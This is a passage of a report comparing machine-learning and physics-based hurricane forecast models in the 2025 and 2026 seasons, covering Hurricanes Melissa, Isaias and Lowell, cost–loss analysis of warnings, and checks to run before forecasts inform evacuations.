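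| HAFS-B | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| IFS | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

News reports somewhat overstated GDMI's success on intensity. Local 10 wrote that it beat the official Atlantic forecast at most lead times. In the NHC's final figures, it did so at three of the eight lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours), by at most 0.8 knots. It tied at 72 hours and did worse at the other four. Still, it beat HCCA from 36 to 96 hours and every regional hurricane model up to day 4.

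GDMI did less well in the eastern Pacific. It led the individual models up to 48 hours, but HAFS-B was better at 60 and 72 hours and HAFS-A at 96 and 120. HCCA beat it at every lead time. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) calls the model the top individual performer of the season for both track and intensity, and combines results from the two basins. With each basin weighted by its number of forecasts, GDMI did have the lowest intensity error of any individual model up to four days, but at five days its error was 19.5 knots and HAFS-A's was 17.4.

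ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill in forecasting intensity. Its errors in the eastern Pacific were larger than the baseline's at every lead time. In the Atlantic they were larger up to 60 hours and only 5–8% smaller after that. HAFS-A, which is also physics-based, beat the baseline by 48% three days ahead in the Atlantic. Whether a machine-learning model beats physics-based models on intensity therefore depends heavily on which physics-based model it is compared with.

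Machine-learning models differed just as widely. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and Mark DeMaria checked the uncorrected AIFS over both basins, and Local 10 published their results. The model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its intensity forecasts had no skill. Their chart labels it AIFI, which suggests that they used a version adjusted to each storm's observed initial position and intensity. If so, the AIFS lost the storm's strength during the forecast even when it started from the right intensity.

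Two machine-learning models produced excellent track forecasts in the 2025 season. Google's was also among the best at forecasting intensity, while the other was among the worst. The most likely reason for the difference is that only Google's was trained on cyclone records.

### Rapid intensification in 2025

The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025, and they made up about 10% of all forecasts. According to the NHC's final report, the official forecast predicted such episodes better than the models did over the 2023 to 2025 seasons combined. Google's model ran in only one of those three seasons, so this finding does not cover it.

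*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) scored only Atlantic forecasts from 2025. The official forecast caught a larger share of the episodes than any model, including GDMI, and had the highest critical success index, which also accounts for false alarms. GDMI did about as well as HWRF, the regional model that preceded HAFS.

That test used only the mean of Google's ensemble, but DeMaria scored the probabilities from the whole ensemble, in both basins. Google's probabilities were the best of the systems he tested at two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter lead times, possibly because strengthening over the next day depends heavily on the current state of the storm's core. Aircraft and satellites can observe the core, but a starting map with 28 km grid spacing shows little of it.

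### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and struck Jamaica a week later with winds of 160 knots, tying the wind speed record for an Atlantic landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives a preliminary toll of 93 deaths. The NHC publishes its reasoning with each forecast, so anyone can check what information its forecasters had.

The first problem was predicting the track. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025), from the morning of 22 October, describes how the models disagreed. The GFS and Google's ensemble mean turned the storm north-east, and many of Google's members took it into Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts kept it drifting slowly north-north-west. The disagreement stemmed from the storm's structure. Westerly winds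 aloft would carry away a tall, upright storm but would affect a shallow, tilted one less. The forecaster, Philippe Papin, expected Melissa to stay tilted and put the track near ECMWF's, but a little to the east because of Google's good record.

*Discussion Number 6*, issued that afternoon, placed the track between HCCA and GDMI. NOAA's regional hurricane models were already forecasting winds above the official 115 knots. A day later, *Discussion Number 10* reported that Google's mean had "abruptly shifted" to the other side of the model tracks, close to ECMWF's forecast, while both versions of HAFS had moved further north and east.

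| Time of forecast (US Eastern) | Wind at the time | Highest official forecast | Google's 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October, 11 a.m. | 45 kt | 105 kt | Many hit Hispaniola |
| 23 October, 5 p.m. | 40 kt | 125 kt | All reach category 3 or higher |
| 25 October, 11 a.m. | 60 kt | 135 kt | About 40 reach category 5 |
| 25 October, 5 p.m. | 80 kt | 140 kt | About 40 reach category 5 |

Melissa was still a lopsided 40-knot storm on 23 October, with its centre partly outside its thunderstorms, when the NHC predicted that it would be a category 4 hurricane at western Jamaica five days later. Google's ensemble supported this forecast, but some of the regional physics-based models predicted an even stronger hurricane.

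On the morning of 25 October, about four in five members of Google's ensemble reached category 5, which begins at 137 knots. Papin wrote in *Discussion Number 17* that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was still uncertain, and he forecast a peak of 135 knots. By late afternoon, satellites and radar showed an eye forming, and the latest HAFS-A run also reached category 5. *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* raised the forecast peak to 140 knots. The NHC had never before forecast category 5 for a storm that was still category 1. That night, a different forecaster kept the 140-knot forecast in *Discussion Number 19*, citing the regional hurricane models and not Google's.

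The two machine-learning models, Google's ensemble and the AIFS, correctly predicted that the storm would move west or slightly south of west that day, while the IFS and HAFS had it drifting west-north-west towards Jamaica. By 11 p.m. Melissa was moving just south of due west. By 27 October, when aircraft measurements supported winds of 145 knots, the official track in *Discussion Number 25* was a blend of HCCA, GDMI and other consensus models.

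According to Reinhart, the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead, and GDMI's track forecasts were equal to or slightly better than the official ones. The forecasters judged how much to trust each model. They discounted the GFS throughout, gave Google's track limited weight on the day it was wrong, and raised their intensity forecast when observations and two very different kinds of model agreed.

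Reinhart credits the NHC with nearly three days' notice of Melissa's category 5 landfall, but the NHC's forecast of 25 October showed a category 5 peak south of Jamaica, then 130 knots (category 4) twelve hours later. The NHC wrote that the storm would be at least category 4 at the coast. Google DeepMind writes that its model predicted a category 5 landfall with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead, but the NHC counted about 80% of members at category 5 strength on 25 October, three days before landfall. The two may have counted different things or used different runs. Google also writes that traditional models wavered between Haiti and Jamaica, but on 22 October its own ensemble leaned towards Hispaniola, the island that includes Haiti.

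ECMWF's systems did much worse on intensity. Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that some members of the physics-based ensemble predicted the rapid intensification in forecasts from 23 to 25 October, though none took the central pressure below 900 hPa. The machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, missed the intensification altogether. Both ensembles turned the storm north too early, so they placed the risk in eastern Jamaica instead of the west. Even ECMWF's analyses had the central pressure about 60 hPa too high once Melissa had intensified, although aircraft were measuring it directly.

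Melissa shows how forecasters can use these models, but it is poor evidence of which model is best. Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that traditional models did better in other cases. KION reported that Google DeepMind also warned against judging its model by a single storm.

### The 2026 season

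Franklin's figures for 2026 run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that GDMI had the smallest track errors of all publicly available guidance, with five-day errors up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. On Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September, GDMI was well ahead on average, although its early forecasts shifted from run to run.

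On intensity, GDMI was about as accurate as the official forecast and did well against HAFS, but HCCA was more accurate than all three. The NHC planned to review which models go into its consensus forecasts before the season, so HCCA may have been using Google's model too. In that case, its success would show the value of blending and correcting forecasts and would not count against machine learning. Franklin's comparison included neither the IFS nor the AIFS. ECMWF introduced its new intensity correction only in August and only for the single forecast, so Lowry advised readers to expect the AIFS ensemble to underestimate hurricane intensity for the rest of the season.

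These results come mostly from the Pacific. A very strong El Niño suppressed storms in the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. Isaias reached hurricane strength in October, so Franklin's September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them major, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026).

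### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias's winds peaked at 120 mph (about 104 knots) in the Gulf, and it came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a category 2 hurricane. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google's forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

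HurriLab, a company that Hogsett started after leaving the NHC, compared the global ensembles afterwards. Its measure, the fair energy score, is in essence the CRPS applied to positions on a map, with an adjustment so that large ensembles gain no advantage. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes three clear groups:

| Ensembles | Result for Isaias |
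|---|---|
| Google's models | Best score at every lead time; landfall time right to within a few hours, three days ahead |
| AIFS ENS and NOAA's AIGEFS | Clearly better than the physics-based ensembles |
| ECMWF's and NOAA's physics-based ensembles | Landfall too far west and at least a day late |

Both physics-based ensembles had track errors more than twice the five-year average. They forecast a storm that was weaker, further west and a day later than the actual one.

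HurriLab's score measures only position. The machine-learning models showed a stronger storm than the physics-based ensembles, but that doesn't establish that AIFS ENS or AIGEFS forecast the wind accurately. The comparison also left out HAFS, the closest competitor to Google's model on intensity.

Google was running several systems by then, including a 64-member version of WeatherNext 3. All the versions scored almost the same on Isaias.

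### How much two seasons can show

The NHC makes a forecast every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic comparison cover only about 15 days of forecasting, from a few long-lived storms. One storm can change such an average substantially. Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20–30% at four to seven days, according to Local 10. The day-5 difference between GDMI and the official forecast, under five nautical miles, is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. HAFS-A's intensity error in the eastern Pacific was smaller at five days than at three, which also suggests that a handful of storms determined the result.

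The 2025 comparison leaves out early storms, including Erick, which intensified rapidly before it struck southern Mexico at category 3. The official forecast badly underestimated that strengthening. Leaving Erick out made the remaining sample easier, and nobody knows how well GDMI would have forecast the storm.

The track results are more secure than the intensity results. GDMI had the most accurate track forecasts in both basins in 2025 and 2026, with different storms and a very different pattern of ocean temperatures, and its margin at several lead times was well above a few per cent. The ranking of the best intensity forecasts is not settled. GDMI was more accurate than HCCA at most Atlantic lead times in 2025, but less accurate in the eastern Pacific that year and in the combined figures for 2026. The NHC results for these seasons do not cover the western Pacific, the Indian Ocean or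 the Southern Hemisphere.

As of Franklin's latest update in mid-October 2026, GDMI's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. These figures are preliminary because the best tracks were not yet final. The NHC published its full report on the 2025 season on 30 March 2026, so the final figures for 2026 will probably come out in spring 2027.

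## How far can warnings and evacuations rely on these models?

A forecast's average error does not show whether it is good enough for a warning. That depends on what it costs to protect people and what it costs to leave them unprotected, which the cost–loss model combines. Protection, such as closing a port or evacuating a coast, costs C each time, and an event that catches people unprepared costs L. In the simplest version, protection prevents the whole loss, and

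total expense = C × (hits + false alarms) + L × misses

*MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses this formula, averaged over all cases, to judge forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead.

Suppose a place has 10 dangerous days in 100. Forecast X predicts 8 of them and gives 10 false alarms. Forecast Y predicts 5 and gives 1 false alarm.

| | Expense if C = 1 and L = 20 | Expense if C = 1 and L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
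| Forecast X | 58 | 22 |
| Forecast Y | 106 | 16 |
| Protecting every day | 100 | 100 |
| Never protecting | 200 | 20 |
| A perfect forecast | 10 | 10 |

When a miss costs 20 times as much as protection, X is far cheaper than Y, and even protecting every day is cheaper than using Y. Y is cheaper when a miss costs only twice as much as protection, and using X then costs more than having no forecast. The two forecasts cost the same when a miss costs four times as much as protection. The critical success index does not take these costs into account and is always higher for Y (0.45, against 0.40 for X), so choosing by that score would lead to the wrong forecast for hazards where a miss is very expensive relative to protection.

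Researchers often express the result as relative economic value, the share of a perfect forecast's saving that a real forecast delivers. With L at 20, a perfect forecast would save 90 compared with protecting every day, and X saves 42, so X's relative economic value is 47%. According to *GenCast* (2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's first ensemble, C is typically about 1–20% of L for severe weather. X is the better forecast throughout that range.

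Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, found the same pattern in ECMWF's two single forecasts. They compared a year of five-day temperature and wind forecasts, from March 2024 to March 2025, for cities exposed to weather hazards. In some cities in southern Europe, the physics-based HRES caught more of the events, so it was the better choice where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss. The machine-learning AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was better where protection was expensive. The preferred model also depended on the place and the variable.

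Smoothing would produce this pattern, because a smoothed forecast crosses a danger threshold less often, which reduces both correct warnings and false alarms. If smoothing is the cause, part of the difference comes from where the threshold is set. A city that knows the AIFS forecasts hot days two degrees too cool can act when it forecasts 33 °C instead of 35 °C. The study covers only one year and one lead time, and it uses ERA5 as the truth, which may favour the AIFS.

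The simple formula treats every event separately. *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti et al., 2026) adds penalties for losses that compound when a forecast misses several events in a row and for trust that declines after repeated false alarms. These penalties often changed which forecast was worth more. In the example of X and Y, if false alarms led people to ignore three of X's eight correct warnings, X's expense with L at 20 would rise from 58 to 115, more than Y's.

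An ensemble forecast lets each user choose the probability at which to act. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. A user who would spend 1 to prevent a loss of 20 therefore benefits from acting when the probability is above 5%. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a machine-learning system's single forecast with its ensemble for unusual warmth one day ahead. The single forecast had value for users with cost–loss ratios of 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for those with ratios of 0.01 to 0.71. The extra low ratios matter most for warnings, because users with low ratios lose the most from a missed event relative to the cost of protection.

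The probabilities have to be roughly right, though. In the earlier example of an ensemble whose cyclones were 20 knots too weak, a 19% chance of a category 4 hurricane appeared as 1.4%, so a user who should act at 5% would have done nothing.

### Errors near a threshold

A 10-knot bias can change an evacuation decision when a hurricane is near a category threshold. Category 4 begins at 113 knots. If a hurricane will reach 130 knots, a forecast of 120 still puts it in the right category. But if it will reach 118, a forecast of 108 makes it a category 3 storm, and an evacuation plan that starts at category 4 isn't used. Forecasts that are consistently too weak make misses more likely, and a miss is the worse kind of error when L is large.

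Messori and colleagues describe a study of Hurricane Helene (2024) in which three machine-learning models predicted the storm's track as well as the GFS did but, unlike the GFS, underestimated its low-level winds. A forecaster could have used those models to decide where to issue warnings, but not how severe those warnings should be.

A stable bias is easier to correct than errors that vary from forecast to forecast, because forecasters can measure it on past storms and subtract it. Nearly all of the raw AIFS's wind error in 2025 was bias of this kind, and a correction removed most of it. The NHC's official forecasts would gain little from such a correction. Cangialosi and colleagues give an average error of 15.8 knots for the Atlantic three days ahead in 2025, with a bias of only −1.5 knots.

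The remaining errors go in both directions. The official forecasts had large errors for Hurricane Humberto, which intensified rapidly, and for Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted. Adding a fixed amount to every wind speed forecast to correct those for Humberto would have made those for Jerry worse. Emergency managers can plan for these errors only by allowing for a range of outcomes.

### Jumps between forecasts

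Suppose a hurricane makes landfall at a town. Four successive forecasts had put landfall 40 km west of the town, while four others had alternated between 40 km west and 40 km east. Both sets missed by the same average distance, but officials using the second might order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again.

The NHC measures a forecast's consistency, meaning how little it changes from one six-hour cycle to the next. Cangialosi and colleagues compared four- and five-day forecasts from the 2023 to 2025 seasons. In both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more consistent and more accurate than the GFS, the IFS, the UK Met Office's model and the corrected consensus HCCA. Another NHC consensus was less consistent than the official forecast but about as accurate, or slightly more accurate in the eastern Pacific. The comparison does not include Google DeepMind's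 model.

Forecasters keep the official track steady by moving it gradually. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that they wait to see whether a shift in the models is a real trend before following it, and that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy as a result. If the shift is real, the official track is late to reflect it.

Hurricane Lowell, in September 2026, illustrates this trade-off. Maui Now's *Lowell is forecast to move close to Kauaʻi County Monday night* (2026) reported that at 5 a.m. on Saturday 5 September, forecasters expected to need watches for the western islands later that day. The same day, Bryan Norcross, FOX Weather's hurricane specialist, wrote in *Hurricane Lowell to slowly turn toward the western Hawaiian Islands this weekend* that sustained hurricane-force winds would miss the islands if the storm behaved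 as expected.

By 11 a.m. on Sunday, the models' forecast tracks had shifted east, towards the islands. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 43* (2026) placed Google's model, GDMI, on the eastern edge of the forecasts, along with HCCA and both versions of HAFS. The forecaster "nudged" the official track east and left Kauai County, which includes Niihau, under a tropical storm warning. Twelve hours later, the models' tracks had shifted further east. *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 45* (2026) moved the official track again and announced a hurricane warning.

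Between those two discussions, the official track at Kauai's latitude moved about 35 km. The average official error one day ahead in the eastern Pacific in 2025 was about 50 km, so an ordinary forecast error was enough to make the difference between a tropical storm warning and a hurricane warning. The change in warning had little to do with intensity, since the forecast wind for Monday evening fell from 95 to 90 knots.

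The National Hurricane Center aims to issue warnings 36 hours ahead. The hurricane warning for Kauai County came less than a day before the center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 49* (2026) reported hurricane-force gusts at two places on Kauai. These were not sustained winds, and the county already had a tropical storm warning. Still, four of the better models were on the correct side of the official track on Sunday morning, and a forecaster who had moved the track all the way to them might have issued the hurricane warning sooner.

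Google's model had a smaller average error than the official forecast, but its early forecasts jumped around, so following it from the start would not clearly have been better. James Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and that its timing was steadier. One storm is not enough to show how much the model's forecasts usually jump around, and nobody has yet published figures on its consistency over a whole season.

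The jumps also reach the public directly. FOX Weather showed its viewers a wind graphic based on Google's model while Lowell was approaching.

### How forecasters use the models

The NHC first used machine-learning weather models in its live forecasting in 2025. Wallace Hogsett, then at the NHC, told the National Weather Service that the centre and its partners tested the models before letting them influence decisions, and that forecasters brought them into use as they gained experience. Cangialosi and colleagues report that some of the models were still under development and their forecasts did not always arrive on time. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of that season nobody knew how much weight to give Google's forecasts.

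By the time of Lowell, forecasters were giving these models a good deal of weight. In the Sunday morning discussion, they described GDMI and HCCA as "typically better-performing" on track, and they moved the official intensity forecast towards GDMI and two consensus forecasts, including HCCA.

Hogsett values machine-learning models chiefly because their errors differ from those of physics-based models, which gives forecasters a better idea of the range of possible outcomes. He also urges people to follow the official forecast, which he calls more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That is no longer true of track accuracy, because GDMI has outperformed the official forecast at most lead times in two seasons. The stronger reasons to follow the official forecast are its consistency and its use of information that a global model lacks. Official track forecasts are more accurate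 when US coastal watches or warnings are in effect, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to the extra observations made at those times, such as those from aircraft inside the storm.

Officials hope to give people more time. In June 2026, FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* reported that Google's model might let forecasters notify people five days before a hurricane instead of three. That would be hard because forecasts of a storm's position are much less accurate at five days. In the Atlantic, two-thirds of the NHC's official position errors over the past five years were within 95 nautical miles at three days and within 200 at five. A model with errors 30% smaller, which was GDMI's best margin at five days in 2026, would reduce the five-day figure to about 140 nautical miles. A five-day evacuation order with the same confidence would still have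 to cover much more coast than a three-day one. Five days' notice is more realistic for cheap precautions, such as checking supplies and moving equipment.

Forecasters also cannot yet explain why a machine-learning model produces a particular forecast. Hogsett calls this a disadvantage and expects a fuller answer in a few years. This matters most when models disagree. With Hurricane Melissa, the forecaster could trace the disagreement to the storm's structure and choose between the models. If a model shifts its predicted track by 200 km for no known reason, a forecaster can only check the model's past record and wait for the next run.

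ECMWF supplies forecasts to national weather services, which issue the public warnings. When ECMWF launched AIFS Single, Florian Pappenberger, then its director of forecasts, described its machine-learning and physics-based systems as complementary and left users to decide which suits them. In its ten-year strategy, ECMWF (2025) plans calibrated products that draw on both.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency that coordinates national weather services, endorsed the use of AI in its forecasting infrastructure in October 2025. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* calls for rigorous verification before any operational use and makes human experts responsible for evaluating the output and interpreting its uncertainty. National services are to remain the authoritative source of public warnings. The guidance sets no minimum performance standard for models, and WMO's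 expert bodies are still working out how to compare the different kinds of system.

Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the Future*, expect that some routine forecasts may become fully automatic, while experts will probably keep checking warnings that protect lives. The cost–loss model supports that division, because an hour of a forecaster's time adds very little to the cost of protection (C), and preventing a single missed warning can save the entire loss (L).

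### Should weather services retire their physics-based models?

The case for retiring physics-based models is that machine-learning models cost much less to run and predict most variables more accurately. The money saved could pay for observations or better analyses.

Adding a poor model to a blend can also make the forecast worse. Suppose one model's typical position error is 100 km, another's is 200 km, and the errors are independent. A simple average of the two has a typical error of 112 km, which is worse than the better model alone. The GFS compared this poorly with Google's model in five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025.

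But the weaker model still contains useful information. If the better forecast gets four-fifths of the weight and the weaker one a fifth, the typical error falls to 89 km. Two equally good models are worth even more to each other. If both have typical errors of 100 km, the error of their average is

100 × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With no correlation the result is 71 km, with a correlation of 0.5 it is 87 km, and with a correlation of 1 the second model adds nothing.

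It therefore matters how independent the two kinds of model are, and this varies from storm to storm. They share their starting data, and both of ECMWF's ensembles made the same mistake on Melissa's track. But the machine-learning ensemble did clearly better on Isaias, so shared starting data does not always lead to the same error. Agreement among several machine-learning models is less reassuring than agreement among the same number of independent models, because most of them were trained on ERA5.

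Blending the two kinds of forecast has also worked in practice. Messori and colleagues cite a study of Typhoon Bebinca that combined weighted physics-based and machine-learning forecasts in real time. The blend predicted the storm's track better than the physics-based forecast did, and its intensity about as well. The machine-learning forecast alone was worse on intensity.

Shared inputs also limit the savings, because someone would still have to run a physics-based model for data assimilation and to produce future training data. Jean and colleagues point out that decades of public spending on observations and assimilation made today's machine-learning models possible.

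Machine-learning forecasts may come to depend less on physics-based systems. Slides from a 2026 user meeting show that ECMWF (2026) is working on an end-to-end machine-learning system alongside its physics-based and hybrid work, and wants to remove all hard dependencies between the two. If forecasts made directly from observations become as good as today's, the argument from shared inputs will be much weaker.

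Unprecedented weather is the remaining reason to keep physics-based models. The University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, which announced the study of records in 2018 and 2020, concludes that machine-learning models must be further evaluated and improved before early-warning systems can use them autonomously. That study tested only single forecasts, and Wessel and colleagues have since found that machine-learning ensembles predict record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Neither result shows how a machine-learning ensemble would handle a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. Physics-based models also have faults, but those faults do not depend on whether such a storm has happened before, so the models are worth keeping as a backup even where they are usually less accurate.

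Weather services can keep using physics-based models while replacing parts of them with machine learning or maintaining fewer models. Messori and colleagues describe a neural network that replaced the radiation calculation in South Korea's operational model. It ran up to 2,000 times faster than the original scheme without making rain or temperature forecasts significantly worse. Not every country needs its own global physics-based model. The evidence is much stronger for keeping a few good ones, along with their assimilation systems and regional hurricane models, than for keeping all of them.

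### Checks before a model informs warnings

Messori and colleagues recommend several tests for forecasts of extremes, and WMO, the NHC and Olivetti and colleagues add others that bear on warnings.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Start all models from the same data | Otherwise the test partly measures the quality of the starting data |
| Use a reference independent of every model, such as weather stations | A model tends to score well against the data that trained it |
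| Report common extremes and unprecedented events separately | Good results on the first do not guarantee good results on the second |
| Score days without an event as well | A test on disasters alone rewards exaggeration |
| Test physical consistency | Wind, pressure and rain that do not fit together can mislead flood or surge forecasts |
| Compare regions and types of event | Accuracy can be poor where observations are sparse |
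| Measure changes from run to run, and late or missing runs | A warning centre needs a steady forecast before its deadline |
| Calculate the expense for real values of C and L | The best forecast for a port may be the wrong one for a hospital |

Messori and colleagues also want more evaluation by people who did not build the models, and find that machine-learning ensembles have had little of it. Jean and colleagues describe an international comparison project, WP-MIP, that is developing common tests for machine-learning, physics-based and hybrid systems.

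A national weather service still has to test a model on its own country's weather. In a WMO pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run Bris, the Norwegian machine-learning model, using a software package from ECMWF. They compare Bris's forecasts with the ones they already use and assess whether the model is accurate and useful enough for early warnings there.
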